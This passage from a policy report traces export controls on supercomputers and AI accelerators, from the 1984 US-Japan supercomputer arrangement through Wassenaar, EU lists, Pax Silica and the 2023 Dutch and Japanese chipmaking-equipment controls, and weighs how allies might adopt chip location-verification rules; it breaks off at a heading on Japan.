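The United States was the only source of supercomputers until Japanese manufacturers became serious competitors in the early 1980s. American officials then opened talks with Japan, which led to a bilateral arrangement in 1984 (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics*, 1995). For seven years the two governments coordinated exports of the ten or so fastest computers, which they identified by name. They did not publish the terms, and the Commerce Department settled the safeguards for each sale informally with the few American manufacturers.

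In June 1991 the governments replaced the list of models with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Like today's TPP, this measure accounted for the length of the numbers a machine processed. Fitzwater (1991), the White House press secretary, announced that the two countries would consult each other before every supercomputer export to a country of security or proliferation concern. Each government had 30 days to review the other's licence applications, so neither could easily win a sale by quietly offering less strict conditions.

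The requirements depended on where the buyer was. Goodman and colleagues describe five levels in the American rules of 1992:

| Destination | What the buyer had to accept |
|---|---|
| The United States and Japan, as supplier states | No controls |
| Major allies, such as Britain and France | Minimal requirements |
| A larger group, including South Korea and Sweden | A safeguards plan |
| Other permitted destinations | A safeguards plan, certified by the buyer's government |
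| Restricted countries, such as Iran | All of these safeguards, though officials would generally refuse the licence |

Japan thus gained free access to American supercomputers as a fellow supplier. The drafts of the Chip Security Act offer allies no such promise.

### What buyers had to do

A safeguards plan was a set of promises that the buyer signed before the United States would issue a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) lists 36 conditions from which officials could choose. (The bureau is now called BIS.) They included:

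- **Access limits.** Security staff would guard the building, approve every user and control the passwords. Nationals of seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, could not use the computer without American permission, and nobody could connect it to an outside network without permission either.
- **Usage records.** The computer would log every job and record enough about each finished program to build a statistical profile of it. Staff would check the logs daily and keep them for at least a year.
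- **Supervision.** The manufacturer's representatives would help to run the security system and be present for important tasks, such as creating accounts. An independent consultant would audit the site every quarter at the buyer's expense, and American officials or the exporter could inspect it at short notice at least once a year.

The buyer also had to promise not to re-export the machine or transfer it within the country without permission. In some cases the manufacturer kept a remote connection through which it could audit the work. Banks, insurers and other purely commercial users usually faced fewer conditions.

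These safeguards were meant to show who was using a computer and for what, which goes well beyond verifying its location. The statistical profiles were an early version of the workload verification that the Senate's chip bill would direct the government to study.

India's purchase of a Cray supercomputer shows how the conditions worked in practice. India wanted at least two machines to forecast the monsoon, but the United States feared that India might use them to design nuclear weapons or let the technology reach the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reports that the two sides reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, after a year of deadlock. They signed the final agreements in October 1987, after India settled for a less powerful model. The minister K. Natwar Singh told India's upper house,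 the Rajya Sabha (1987), that this model had identical processors to the one India had first requested, but a lower capacity.

The machine went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi and remained under direct American security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*. Cray officials later defended the safeguards by pointing to Indian press complaints that aeronautical engineers had been refused time on the machine. If those complaints were accurate, the access limits worked but caused some resentment. The arrangement with Japan probably strengthened Washington's position, because India could not expect easier terms from a Japanese manufacturer.

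### How well the safeguards worked

Goodman and colleagues found few examples of hostile states secretly acquiring and using Western supercomputers during the Cold War. This finding is encouraging, but it covers Cold War computer controls in general and does not isolate the effect of the arrangement with Japan. Any smuggling that went undetected would also be missing from the record.

There is less evidence on whether Japan applied the same standards. American manufacturers suspected that their Japanese competitors got easier treatment, and this was hard to disprove because the terms were unpublished. But the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, described Japan's controls as equally strict in its article *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*.

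By the 1990s the United States, which had first proposed the controls, wanted to loosen them but needed Japan's agreement. It sought to raise the threshold to 2,000 Mtops, but the two governments settled on 1,500, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994). The Wisconsin Project quotes a later State Department memo that suggested ending the arrangement unless Japan accepted a higher threshold.

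Technical progress was the bigger problem. Ordinary workstations were becoming as fast as the supercomputers of a few years earlier, and in January 1996 the United States abolished the supercomputer category. Civilian buyers in countries such as China and India could now get machines of up to 7,000 Mtops without an individual licence, about 36 times the 1991 threshold. Goodman and colleagues had argued that governments could no longer control the spread of computers below 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, and that this limit would soon rise to about 7,500. GAO, Congress's audit office, disputed the evidence for this claim in its testimony *Export Controls*. It found that in 1998 countries in the same group as China still could not buy computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

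Each increase in the threshold also affected machines buyers already owned. Under the 1994 rule, most licence conditions lapsed once a computer no longer needed an individual licence. A chip security requirement tied to a fixed TPP threshold could lapse in the same way, even if the older chips were still useful in large numbers.

Inspections also depended on the buyer's government. Congress required checks on all high-performance computers exported from November 1997 to the group of countries that included China and India, but the Commerce Department did not visit computers that had reached China before the U.S. and Chinese governments made an inspection arrangement in June 1998.

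### From supercomputers to accelerators

The arrangement with Japan is good evidence that two producing states can set common conditions for buyers without a treaty if each can see what the other plans to sell. It also shows that buyers will accept intrusive supervision when they badly want a machine and have no other supplier.

Accelerators would be much harder to supervise than supercomputers were. Manufacturers sold supercomputers in small numbers, for tens of millions of dollars each, and often maintained them on site, so moving one secretly would have been difficult. Accelerators are small, and a single data centre may contain tens of thousands of them, so a modern scheme would have to automate most of the supervision. Japan also had different incentives, because it made complete supercomputers that competed with American ones, whereas today's allies mainly supply chipmaking machines,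 memory and manufacturing for American designs.

COCOM had political advantages that a chip agreement would lack. Its members regarded the Soviet Union as a military threat, and even French officials who disliked the committee told OTA that they supported controls on weapons. Members disagreed about civilian goods with military uses, a category that includes accelerators. The allies also had relatively little trade to lose. Communist countries bought a small share of Japan's exports in the 1970s, whereas China is now a major market for Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment and for Korean memory.

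Dependence on American protection has changed less. OTA thought this dependence had helped bring Japan into COCOM. The pipe embargo of 1962 succeeded best in West Germany, where Washington had the most influence. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan still rely heavily on American military support, which gives Washington leverage over them even without the aid of the 1950s. Despite American leverage, COCOM's members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, no state can veto another's sale.

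## The Wassenaar Arrangement's veto and the controls agreed outside it

The Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, is the main international body for export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its 42 members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Russia, but not China or Taiwan. Any member, including Russia, can block changes to the common rules. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies have increasingly adopted new technology controls in parallel under their own laws, without waiting for agreement among Wassenaar's members. These "plurilateral" controls are a more likely route to common chip security rules than Wassenaar.

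### What the members have agreed

Thirty-three states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996, named it after a town in the Netherlands and based it in Vienna. It is not a treaty. *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter by Brockmann and Héau for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that the arrangement's rules bind members politically but not legally. Each government carries them out through its own legislation.

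The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, *Initial Elements* (1996), commits members to require export licences for everything on two lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods. Each state has "sole responsibility" for deciding whether to grant a licence. The duty to control listed goods is also weaker than this commitment suggests, because France, Russia and Ukraine recorded in a footnote that they treat the dual-use list as a reference list.

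The members' stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons and related technology. COCOM existed to restrict sales to the communist states, but Wassenaar's founders agreed that their arrangement would not target any state or group of states. They also agreed that it would not impede genuine civilian trade.

Members do have to share information about their licence decisions. If the Netherlands refuses to license the sale of a machine on the more sensitive part of the dual-use list to a Chinese buyer, it should tell the other members within 60 days. Japan may still sell the buyer an equivalent machine, but if it approves the sale within three years of the Dutch refusal, it must notify the others within 60 days. In COCOM, any member could have vetoed the Japanese sale. Wassenaar has neither a veto nor a no-undercut rule, under which members agree not to sell a buyer what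 another member has refused to sell it. For less sensitive goods, members report their refusals only twice a year, in aggregate.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement make all decisions by consensus, including whether to admit new members, at a plenary that usually meets once a year. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, adding a technology to the control list can take up to three years, much longer than the drafts of the Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department for introducing location checks.

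The lists nevertheless influence countries outside the arrangement. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of the secretariat, called them "a global standard" and "a public good" that any country may use. CSIS notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls without being members. Taiwan can therefore adopt a new Wassenaar entry into its own rules, although it has no say in writing it.

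### What has failed and what still passes

Members keep their discussions confidential, so outsiders cannot compile a full list of blocked proposals. In the clearest reported case, Russia reportedly blocked American proposals for new controls on some quantum technology. Brockmann and Héau base this claim on a public talk by Alan Estevez, then the US under secretary in charge of export controls. The talk is one official's account, and his government was already promoting alternatives to Wassenaar, but the claim is plausible.

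The evidence on chips is thinner. In 2023 the Netherlands indicated that it would propose Wassenaar controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, modelled on its own national ones. The Dutch trade minister did not expect consensus and thought that Russia might block the proposal. Although this was only a prediction, a government that expects its proposal to be blocked has good reason to act outside the Arrangement first.

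Russia is only one cause of delay. Members had already discussed controls on several emerging technologies for years without agreeing, and some of these technologies change so quickly that a new control can be partly out of date by the time all members accept it. The pandemic also interrupted the work. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) describes that year's plenary as the first since 2019.

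Members have continued to agree on less contentious changes. In 2023 they added controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components, updated existing controls on high-performance electronics, and clarified entries on sonar, optical sensors and encryption. At the plenary of 3–4 December 2025, which Japan chaired, members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The statement mentions no change to the controls on accelerators or chipmaking equipment.

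The arrangement works as a technical body, although its members cannot agree on the most disputed technologies. It has done better than the equivalent groups for nuclear and missile technology, whose members could not even agree on a public statement after their plenaries in 2022 and 2023. Brockmann and Héau saw no prospect of the arrangement collapsing soon.

The arrangement's next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026. South Korea holds the chair this year and the Netherlands chairs the Experts Group. This gives two of the states that matter most for accelerators some influence over the agenda, but neither can overrule an objection.

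### Why members cannot simply expel Russia

American and European officials have discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" since at least January 2024. The phrase can mean either expelling Russia or carrying on without its agreement.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document contains no procedure for expelling a member, and because decisions require consensus, creating one would need Russia's consent. Russia has no reason to give it, since its seat lets it block controls that would harm it. William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, argues in CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* that other members would probably oppose an expulsion too, and that the result would be "Wassenaar minus three or four".

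Acting without Russia's agreement is easier. Member states could negotiate a list change as usual and, if only Russia opposed it, adopt it in their national laws. VDMA, an association of German and European machinery makers, has asked governments to do this. Its member companies would get similar rules in most of their competitors' countries, and technical definitions that specialists from many states had already examined. But no member state would have even a political duty to adopt the change, and Russia would still take part in the discussions.

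### Whether Wassenaar could carry a location rule

Russia's departure alone would not make Wassenaar suitable for location verification, because the arrangement's lists only identify goods that need a licence. They do not require manufacturers to add security features or exporters to track products after sale.

Members could use the lists to encourage manufacturers to include chip security features without requiring them. They could, for example, exempt accelerators with a working location mechanism from control, but a government that no longer licensed these chips could not use licence conditions to make the exporter keep the mechanism running. It would be better to keep all powerful accelerators under control and put those without the mechanism on the sensitive part of the list, so that members would report each refusal individually.

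Guidance would be closer to what Wassenaar already does. The arrangement publishes 25 documents on best practices and procedures, and in 2025 members updated the one on companies' internal compliance programmes. A similar document could describe a sound location check, including how often a chip should report and how soon an exporter should investigate a missing signal. It would not be binding, but governments inside or outside the arrangement could copy from it if they wanted a rule.

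Wassenaar members could also use its information exchange to report missing accelerators. They already use it to share what they know about risky buyers and suspicious attempts to acquire goods. But as long as Russia is a member, it would receive these reports too and learn which diversion routes the allies had discovered. Few allies would want to share that with a government they are trying to keep from getting chips.

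The House's June 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act covers only diversion to places such as China, which is hard to reconcile with Wassenaar's promise not to target particular states. The Senate's earlier version covers any unlicensed location and would fit better. Members such as India, South Africa and Turkey would still have to accept a rule based on it, and they might see even a neutral rule as an American measure against China.

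Even a unanimous decision would leave out Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, none of which is a member.

### The American licence exception of 2024

The United States took a different approach on 6 September 2024, when BIS introduced controls on quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, an advanced transistor design and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). It also created a licence exception that allows exports to countries with equivalent controls without an individual licence.

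A country qualifies separately for each technology. If it controls a certain quantum component in the same way as the United States, American firms can send it that component without a licence. They still need a licence for a chipmaking tool that the country does not control. CSIS counted eleven countries that had adopted or announced suitable controls by late 2024: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. Together they were eligible for 24 technologies, though not every country was eligible for all 24. South Korea and Taiwan were not among the eleven.

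The timing suggests that governments coordinated some of these rules. CSIS's chronology lists new American controls on 6 September, Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment on 7 September and Japanese controls on chips and quantum computing on 8 September. France, Britain, Canada and Italy had introduced similar controls earlier in the year, and Norway followed in October. Norway's government said that controls work only if as many countries as possible adopt them.

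BIS could use the same method for chip security by waiving licences for accelerators going to any country that requires location checks equivalent to US ones. No state could veto the arrangement, and each would keep its own law. The waiver would also be a more definite reward than anything in the drafts of the Chip Security Act.

The reward would be worth most to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, since BIS's rule of November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips there. It would be worth much less to an ally whose companies can already buy accelerators without a licence. The United States would also decide alone what counts as equivalent and could change its mind, so an ally that had passed a law to qualify could not be sure of keeping the benefit. CSIS warns that if partners do not adopt equivalent controls, Washington may go back to imposing its rules abroad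 unilaterally.

South Korea's recent changes show how much similar controls can differ. Its revised list, which took effect on 1 September 2026, covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000, compared with 4,800 in the United States. *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), a guide by the law firm Yulchon, adds that the United States also controls some less powerful chips if they pack enough performance into a small area, a test the Korean entry lacks. Nvidia's older A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, above the American threshold but below the Korean one.

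The gap is less serious than it looks. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, well above both thresholds. American rules may still apply to a chip that leaves South Korea if it contains enough American content or if a foreign direct product rule covers it. The revision also closed a larger gap. The previous Korean entry covered only chips that exceeded both a TPP threshold and a limit on how fast they could exchange data, so a designer could avoid it by slowing a chip's connections.

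The revised Korean rules also require exporters to verify the identity of the buyer and end user before applying for a licence, and to consult the licensing authority if a foreign customer later asks for consent to resell the goods. Officials can make these duties licence conditions, and breaking a condition can lead to up to five years in prison. The rules do not prescribe a verification method, so a location check could become one accepted method. That would be a smaller step for South Korea than copying the American bill.

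Officials can compare thresholds because they are numbers, but it would be harder to judge whether two states' location checks are equivalent. One state might accept yearly audits while another required hourly signals from the chip, and both could claim to have a location-verification rule. BIS would have to decide how reliably a check must detect a missing chip before it could decide whose rules were good enough.

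### The European Union's list

Free movement of goods complicates national controls within the European Union. Valdis Dombrovskis, a vice-president of the European Commission, pointed out in 2024 that a company can move goods from a member state that controls them to one that may not control them, and export them from there. If only the Netherlands required location checks on exported accelerators, a dealer could take the accelerators to Belgium and ship them from Antwerp.

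The EU's common list of dual-use goods had traditionally followed the decisions of Wassenaar and the other regimes. As Russia's veto held up new entries, several member states introduced their own controls. The Confederation of Finnish Industries complained that these unilateral decisions did not match. In 2024 the Commission proposed a legal framework to let member states adopt controls agreed in Wassenaar even if Russia had vetoed them.

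In September 2025 the EU updated its common list and went beyond what the regimes had agreed. The additions, according to Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls*, a law firm's summary, include:

- Specialized equipment for quantum computing and other quantum technology.
- Materials and equipment for making and testing advanced semiconductors.
- Advanced computing chips, and electronic assemblies that contain them.

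Britain announced on 20 November 2025 that it was adopting the same additions. Wassenaar's discussions are secret, so it is hard to tell whether Russia had blocked these exact entries, but they cover the fields in which Russia reportedly blocked proposals or the Dutch minister expected it to do so. Yulchon attributes South Korea's new entries on chips and chipmaking equipment to the multilateral regimes, although they resemble entries that Shibolet says were added outside those regimes.

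The entry for advanced computing chips matters most for location verification, because it should cover accelerators. It gives customs officers in Rotterdam or Hamburg grounds in European law to stop an unlicensed shipment to a buyer outside the EU, even if American rules do not apply. Like Wassenaar's lists, the update does not require any security feature, so a European location rule would have to come through licence conditions or separate legislation.

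The update also shows that European governments will act together on advanced chips without Russia's agreement. They used a familiar instrument, a list of goods that applies to every destination. A duty to monitor customers' data centres would be a much bigger change and would probably meet more resistance.

### Proposals for a new regime

Some researchers and former officials, most of them American, want to create a fifth export-control regime, alongside Wassenaar and the groups for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology. They began to make the case in detail in 2022, when the allies had just coordinated sweeping controls on Russia and Belarus. Several governments had shown they could restrict goods outside the regimes' lists, but supporters of a new regime feared that this cooperation would fade without a permanent structure.

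In this plan, a core group of technologically advanced democracies would agree on controls for purposes outside Wassenaar's mandate, including countering China's use of civilian technology for its military and preventing the use of surveillance technology in human rights abuses. Members could set rules for particular countries, buyers and uses as well as for listed goods. Each would have to pass laws that allowed such controls and hire enough staff to enforce them. In return, members would trade more freely with each other, and the United States would exempt their exports from most of its extraterritorial rules. It had already given partners a similar exemption from its controls on Russia.

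This plan would suit location verification better than Wassenaar does. Members could agree on a common licence condition and enforce it together, and the exemption would give allies a strong reason to join.

Reinsch prefers several "mini-regimes", each covering one technology and limited to the countries that produce it. He argues that a small group of producers can agree more easily, and that the United States had essentially taken this approach with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking tools. For accelerators, the natural members would be the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would have more interests in common than Wassenaar's members do, but if they kept the consensus rule, the Netherlands could still block a decision as effectively as Russia can in Wassenaar.

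CSIS reports that experts consider it impractical for most governments to build another international institution. It also reports that many countries rely on Wassenaar's lists in their domestic law, so abandoning the arrangement could weaken controls that work. That reliance is a good argument against replacing Wassenaar but not against adding a fifth regime, whose supporters want to keep the existing four.

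The objection about China is more serious. European governments fear that Beijing would see a regime aimed explicitly at China as a provocation and retaliate against their trade and investment. They also worry that the rules might benefit American companies at the expense of their own. Supporters of a fifth regime concede that allies will find it harder to agree about China than about Russia's invasion. A location rule might be easier to accept than a ban because sales to approved buyers could continue, but it would not remove suspicion of American motives.

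A producers' group would also leave out the countries through which smugglers move chips. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls and that nearly 150 have weak oversight. Japan's trade ministry recognized this problem in April 2024, when it suggested cooperating with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, none of which belongs to Wassenaar.

### Pax Silica

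Pax Silica is the newest grouping and includes some of these countries. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to reduce dependence on China for the minerals, components and manufacturing that AI requires. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the founding declaration. The declaration is not binding, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*.

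Pax Silica's membership has grown quickly. India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Sweden, Finland, Norway and the Philippines were among those that joined in the first half of 2026. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands followed in June, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica, la alianza de EE.UU* (2026) reports that Paraguay joined in October and that its president spoke of supplying clean energy for AI and attracting investment. Countries at such different points in the supply chain have little reason to want the same export controls, and the prospect of investment probably attracts many of them more than the security aims do.

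On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full. The table shows the positions of the five chip-supplying states and two important buyers of accelerators.

| | Wassenaar member | Joined Pax Silica | Signed the San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
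| Netherlands | Yes | Yes, June 2026 | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | No | Invited, but had not signed by mid-2026 | No |
| Singapore | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | Yes |

The San Francisco Declaration does not mention on-chip security or location verification, but it defines "sensitive technologies" as goods whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, which is broad enough to include accelerators. The signatories also reaffirm a commitment from the founding declaration to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies". The word "respective" leaves each government with its own rules.

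The signatories plan to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five. One would cover the security and resilience of "super intelligence", a term that some participants take to mean AI in general. Another would cover supply chain cooperation, and a third "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", which the declaration does not explain. Any of these could take up location checks. Singapore's participation would be especially useful, given the suspicions about Megaspeed. But Malaysia and Thailand did not sign the declaration. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign it either, so a working group might draft a chip rule without two of the five supplier states.

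Taiwan has taken part in some of Pax Silica's summit sessions without signing, according to Tom's Hardware. It could adopt a common rule through its own law, as it has done with Wassenaar's lists, but it would again have less say in the drafting than member states.

The Netherlands was cautious about joining. It took part from December 2025 as a "non-signing partner" and signed six months later, when the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, visited Washington. There he also objected to the MATCH Act, which could stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to China. He had said in May that the Dutch starting point was "that every country is responsible for its own laws". Signing did not settle the Netherlands' main dispute with the United States over chip exports. If a working group proposed location checks, the Dutch government would still have to decide whether it wanted them and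 whether Dutch and European law allowed it to impose them.

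## The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023, and what each ally's law allows

In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding with the United States and wrote their own export controls on chipmaking equipment, following rules that the United States had imposed on China the previous October. This is the closest recent precedent for allies adopting an American chip security rule. The three countries' controls differ partly because their laws give their governments different powers. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could probably all attach location checks to an export licence, but they would probably need new legislation to require location verification in chips sold at home.

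### How the three governments aligned

The American rules of 7 October 2022 restricted sales to China of advanced accelerators and the equipment needed to make them. SWP, a German foreign-policy institute, notes that the United States acted without its allies' explicit consent or a commitment from them to follow. American companies supplied only 42 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment, so the controls would work poorly if Dutch and Japanese companies kept selling to China.

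In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the dangers of China acquiring ASML's technology, and they agreed to limit exports of its EUV machines. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston, who describe this in their 2025 survey of allied law for CSIS, also cite a Dutch defence ministry memo from October 2020. In it, the ministry concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO member would have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The ministry also mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from the United States. The Dutch government therefore had its own security reasons for the 2023 controls, although American pressure clearly mattered.

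In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed to adopt at least some of the American equipment controls. The governments did not publish the terms, so outsiders have to infer them from the regulations that followed. Both allies announced their plans in March. Japan's controls took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September.

Chinese companies used the interval to stockpile. According to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites, China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. A location rule could have the same problem, because the June 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act allows a year before the requirement applies, and smugglers could use that year to buy accelerators without a location mechanism.

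### What the controls cover

The Dutch regulation is narrower than Japan's, which covers 23 types of equipment. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that it would cover technologies in which the Netherlands has a "unique and leading position", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Previews New Chip Export Controls; Expects to Publish Before Summer* (2023). These included some deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which use longer-wavelength light than EUV machines and print coarser patterns.

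The table compares the controls as they first took effect.

| | United States, October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | Netherlands, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations | China | No particular country named | All countries outside the EU |
| Licence applications | General presumption of refusal for controlled chips | Reportedly no presumption of refusal | Case by case |
| Unlisted goods for advanced Chinese chip factories | Licence required | No equivalent | No equivalent |
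| Citizens' work for those factories | Licence required | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Chinese chip firms named as restricted buyers | Yes, on the Entity List | None published | None published |

Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, predicted most of these gaps in Senate testimony in February 2023, before either ally had published its regulation. He concluded that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to sell China goods and services that their American competitors could not. Two years later, CSIS found that the gaps remained.

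However, the published regulations may not be the whole arrangement. In June 2024 a Reuters source described a restricted list of at least five Chinese factories, including one owned by the chipmaker SMIC. American officials wanted the allies to help extend the list (Silicon UK's *US Urges Netherlands, Japan To Increase Chip Kit Restrictions For China*). If the Dutch and Japanese were already refusing licences for those factories, they had an end-user control in practice. CSIS says only that no ally had "publicly" imposed such controls on Chinese AI and chip companies. Governments could also agree privately on licence conditions for accelerators, but outsiders would then struggle to tell whether each country was applying them.

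Servicing caused particular friction. Chipmaking machines need maintenance and spare parts, so a government that controls servicing has some influence over a machine after its sale. The United States had barred American firms from servicing equipment in China. In April 2024, American officials visited the Netherlands to try to stop ASML from servicing some of its machines in China, but two months later its existing service contracts were still in force. CSIS later reported an allegation that the Dutch government had declined to renew ASML's licence to service its machines in China and supply parts. Some servicing evidently continued, because the MATCH Act would restrict it. Location verification would also create duties that continue after a sale, and the dispute suggests that allies may find these harder to accept than a licence requirement at the border.

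### What the governments said they were doing

American officials openly aimed their controls at China, whereas the allies avoided naming it. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said in March 2023, "We do not have one particular country in mind with these measures." Schreinemacher described Dutch policy as "country-neutral" and said officials would consider the product, its use, the buyer and the destination in each case. According to the Dutch technology magazine Computable, the Dutch foreign ministry also stressed that a licence requirement was not an export ban. Computable nevertheless concluded that the regulation was mainly meant for China.

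In the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), Schreinemacher gave "national security grounds" as the reason for the decision. These grounds also gave her the legal basis she needed, since EU law lets a member state add its own controls for reasons of public security. JD Supra reports that she chose a national list because Russia would probably have vetoed a change to the Wassenaar list, and that she wanted any further restrictions to be multilateral.

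The neutral wording may also have been meant to limit Chinese retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned that cooperation with the American controls would "not be without consequences". A later case showed that the risk was real. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips, partly because of American pressure, and China's response disrupted supply chains as far away as Honda's factories in Mexico.

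A location rule could also use neutral wording. The Dutch or Japanese government could require checks on accelerators sold to any country and apply them more strictly where the risk of diversion is high. The wording would fit the allies' existing practice, but China might still treat the rule as hostile.

### Extensions since 2023

Both allies have added to their controls several times:

- **September 2024.** The Netherlands required licences for less advanced DUV machines. Japan added scanning electron microscopes and technology for gate-all-around transistors, a newer design that gives better control of the current.
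- **October 2024.** The Netherlands introduced a separate set of national controls on quantum technology, semiconductors and additive manufacturing.
- **January 2025.** The Netherlands announced controls on more measuring and testing equipment, and on software that helps to optimize chip production, from April. Japan proposed to add 21 items to its list.
- **November 2025.** The Netherlands withdrew the controls of October 2024 and amended its equipment regulation, according to Staatscourant's *intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025), an order in the official gazette. It probably no longer needed the separate controls because the EU had added similar goods to its common list two months earlier.

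The alignment has therefore lasted more than three years and broadened, despite its commercial cost. China accounted for about half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024 and 27 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, so the controls still allow substantial trade. In October 2024 the leaders of a House committee on China wrote to Japan's ambassador to demand "urgent action" on equipment sales.

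The United States may now find it harder to negotiate a similar arrangement for accelerators. In CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter report that BIS has lost many experts who negotiated the earlier deals and has greatly reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments. Negotiating a location rule would require that expertise, because officials would have to agree on how often chips must report and what counts as a reliable reply.

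### Four kinds of legal power

CSIS compares the allies' laws by whether they provide for list-based, end-user, end-use and services controls. Services controls restrict what a country's citizens and companies may do for a foreign customer, even if the goods involved do not need a licence. For example, an American engineer who helps run an advanced chip factory in China needs a licence for the work itself.

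All four allies can control listed goods. Their other powers mostly concern weapons of mass destruction and military uses. American law was once similar, but in October 2022 BIS declared that helping China produce advanced chips could amount to support for weapons of mass destruction. The allies have not adopted this interpretation, and none of them has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

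In their 2023 regulations, the Dutch and Japanese governments used existing national powers to control equipment that was not on the Wassenaar list. This contradicts Benson and Linafelter's claim that neither government can control goods unless they are on that list. The claim is stronger for controls that go beyond a list of goods, because those controls might well require slow and contentious legislation.

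### The Netherlands and the European Union

The Netherlands controls exports under Regulation 2021/821, the EU's dual-use regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Annex I lists the goods that need a licence to leave the EU, and Article 9 allows a member state to control other goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch equipment controls, set out in the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), are based on Article 4 of the Strategic Goods Decree, which gives effect to Article 9 in Dutch law. A separate law, the Strategic Services Act, covers services.

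The Netherlands has the following powers:

- **List-based controls.** The government can require licences for goods in Annex I and add goods of its own.
- **End-user controls.** CSIS finds none. The EU can restrict particular companies through sanctions, but these need the unanimous agreement of its members.
- **End-use controls.** Unlisted goods can need a licence if the buyer may use them for weapons of mass destruction, certain military purposes or cyber-surveillance.
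- **Services controls.** These cover weapons of mass destruction, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods that someone exported illegally.

None of these powers would let the Dutch government require a licence for an otherwise uncontrolled accelerator simply because a Chinese company planned to train a large AI model on it.

The EU cannot fill the gaps in enforcement. The European Commission does not process licence applications, investigate violations or prosecute offenders, and a national government could in theory approve every application it received. In the Netherlands, exporters apply to the Central Import and Export Office, which is part of Dutch Customs. They can submit a trial application to find out whether a sale is likely to get a licence, according to the customs form from Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority.

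The Dutch licence requirement for chipmaking equipment applies only to exports outside the EU (Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment*). A Dutch location rule with the same limit would still let exporters route accelerators through Belgium. The EU has a stricter list, Annex IV, of highly sensitive goods that need a licence even to move between member states. Adding accelerators to it would close the gap but burden Europe's own data centres.

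The location of even a very large machine can be disputed. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that Washington feared one of its EUV machines might be in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). That did not rule out a resale by a customer, which is the kind of question a location requirement is meant to answer.

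### Japan

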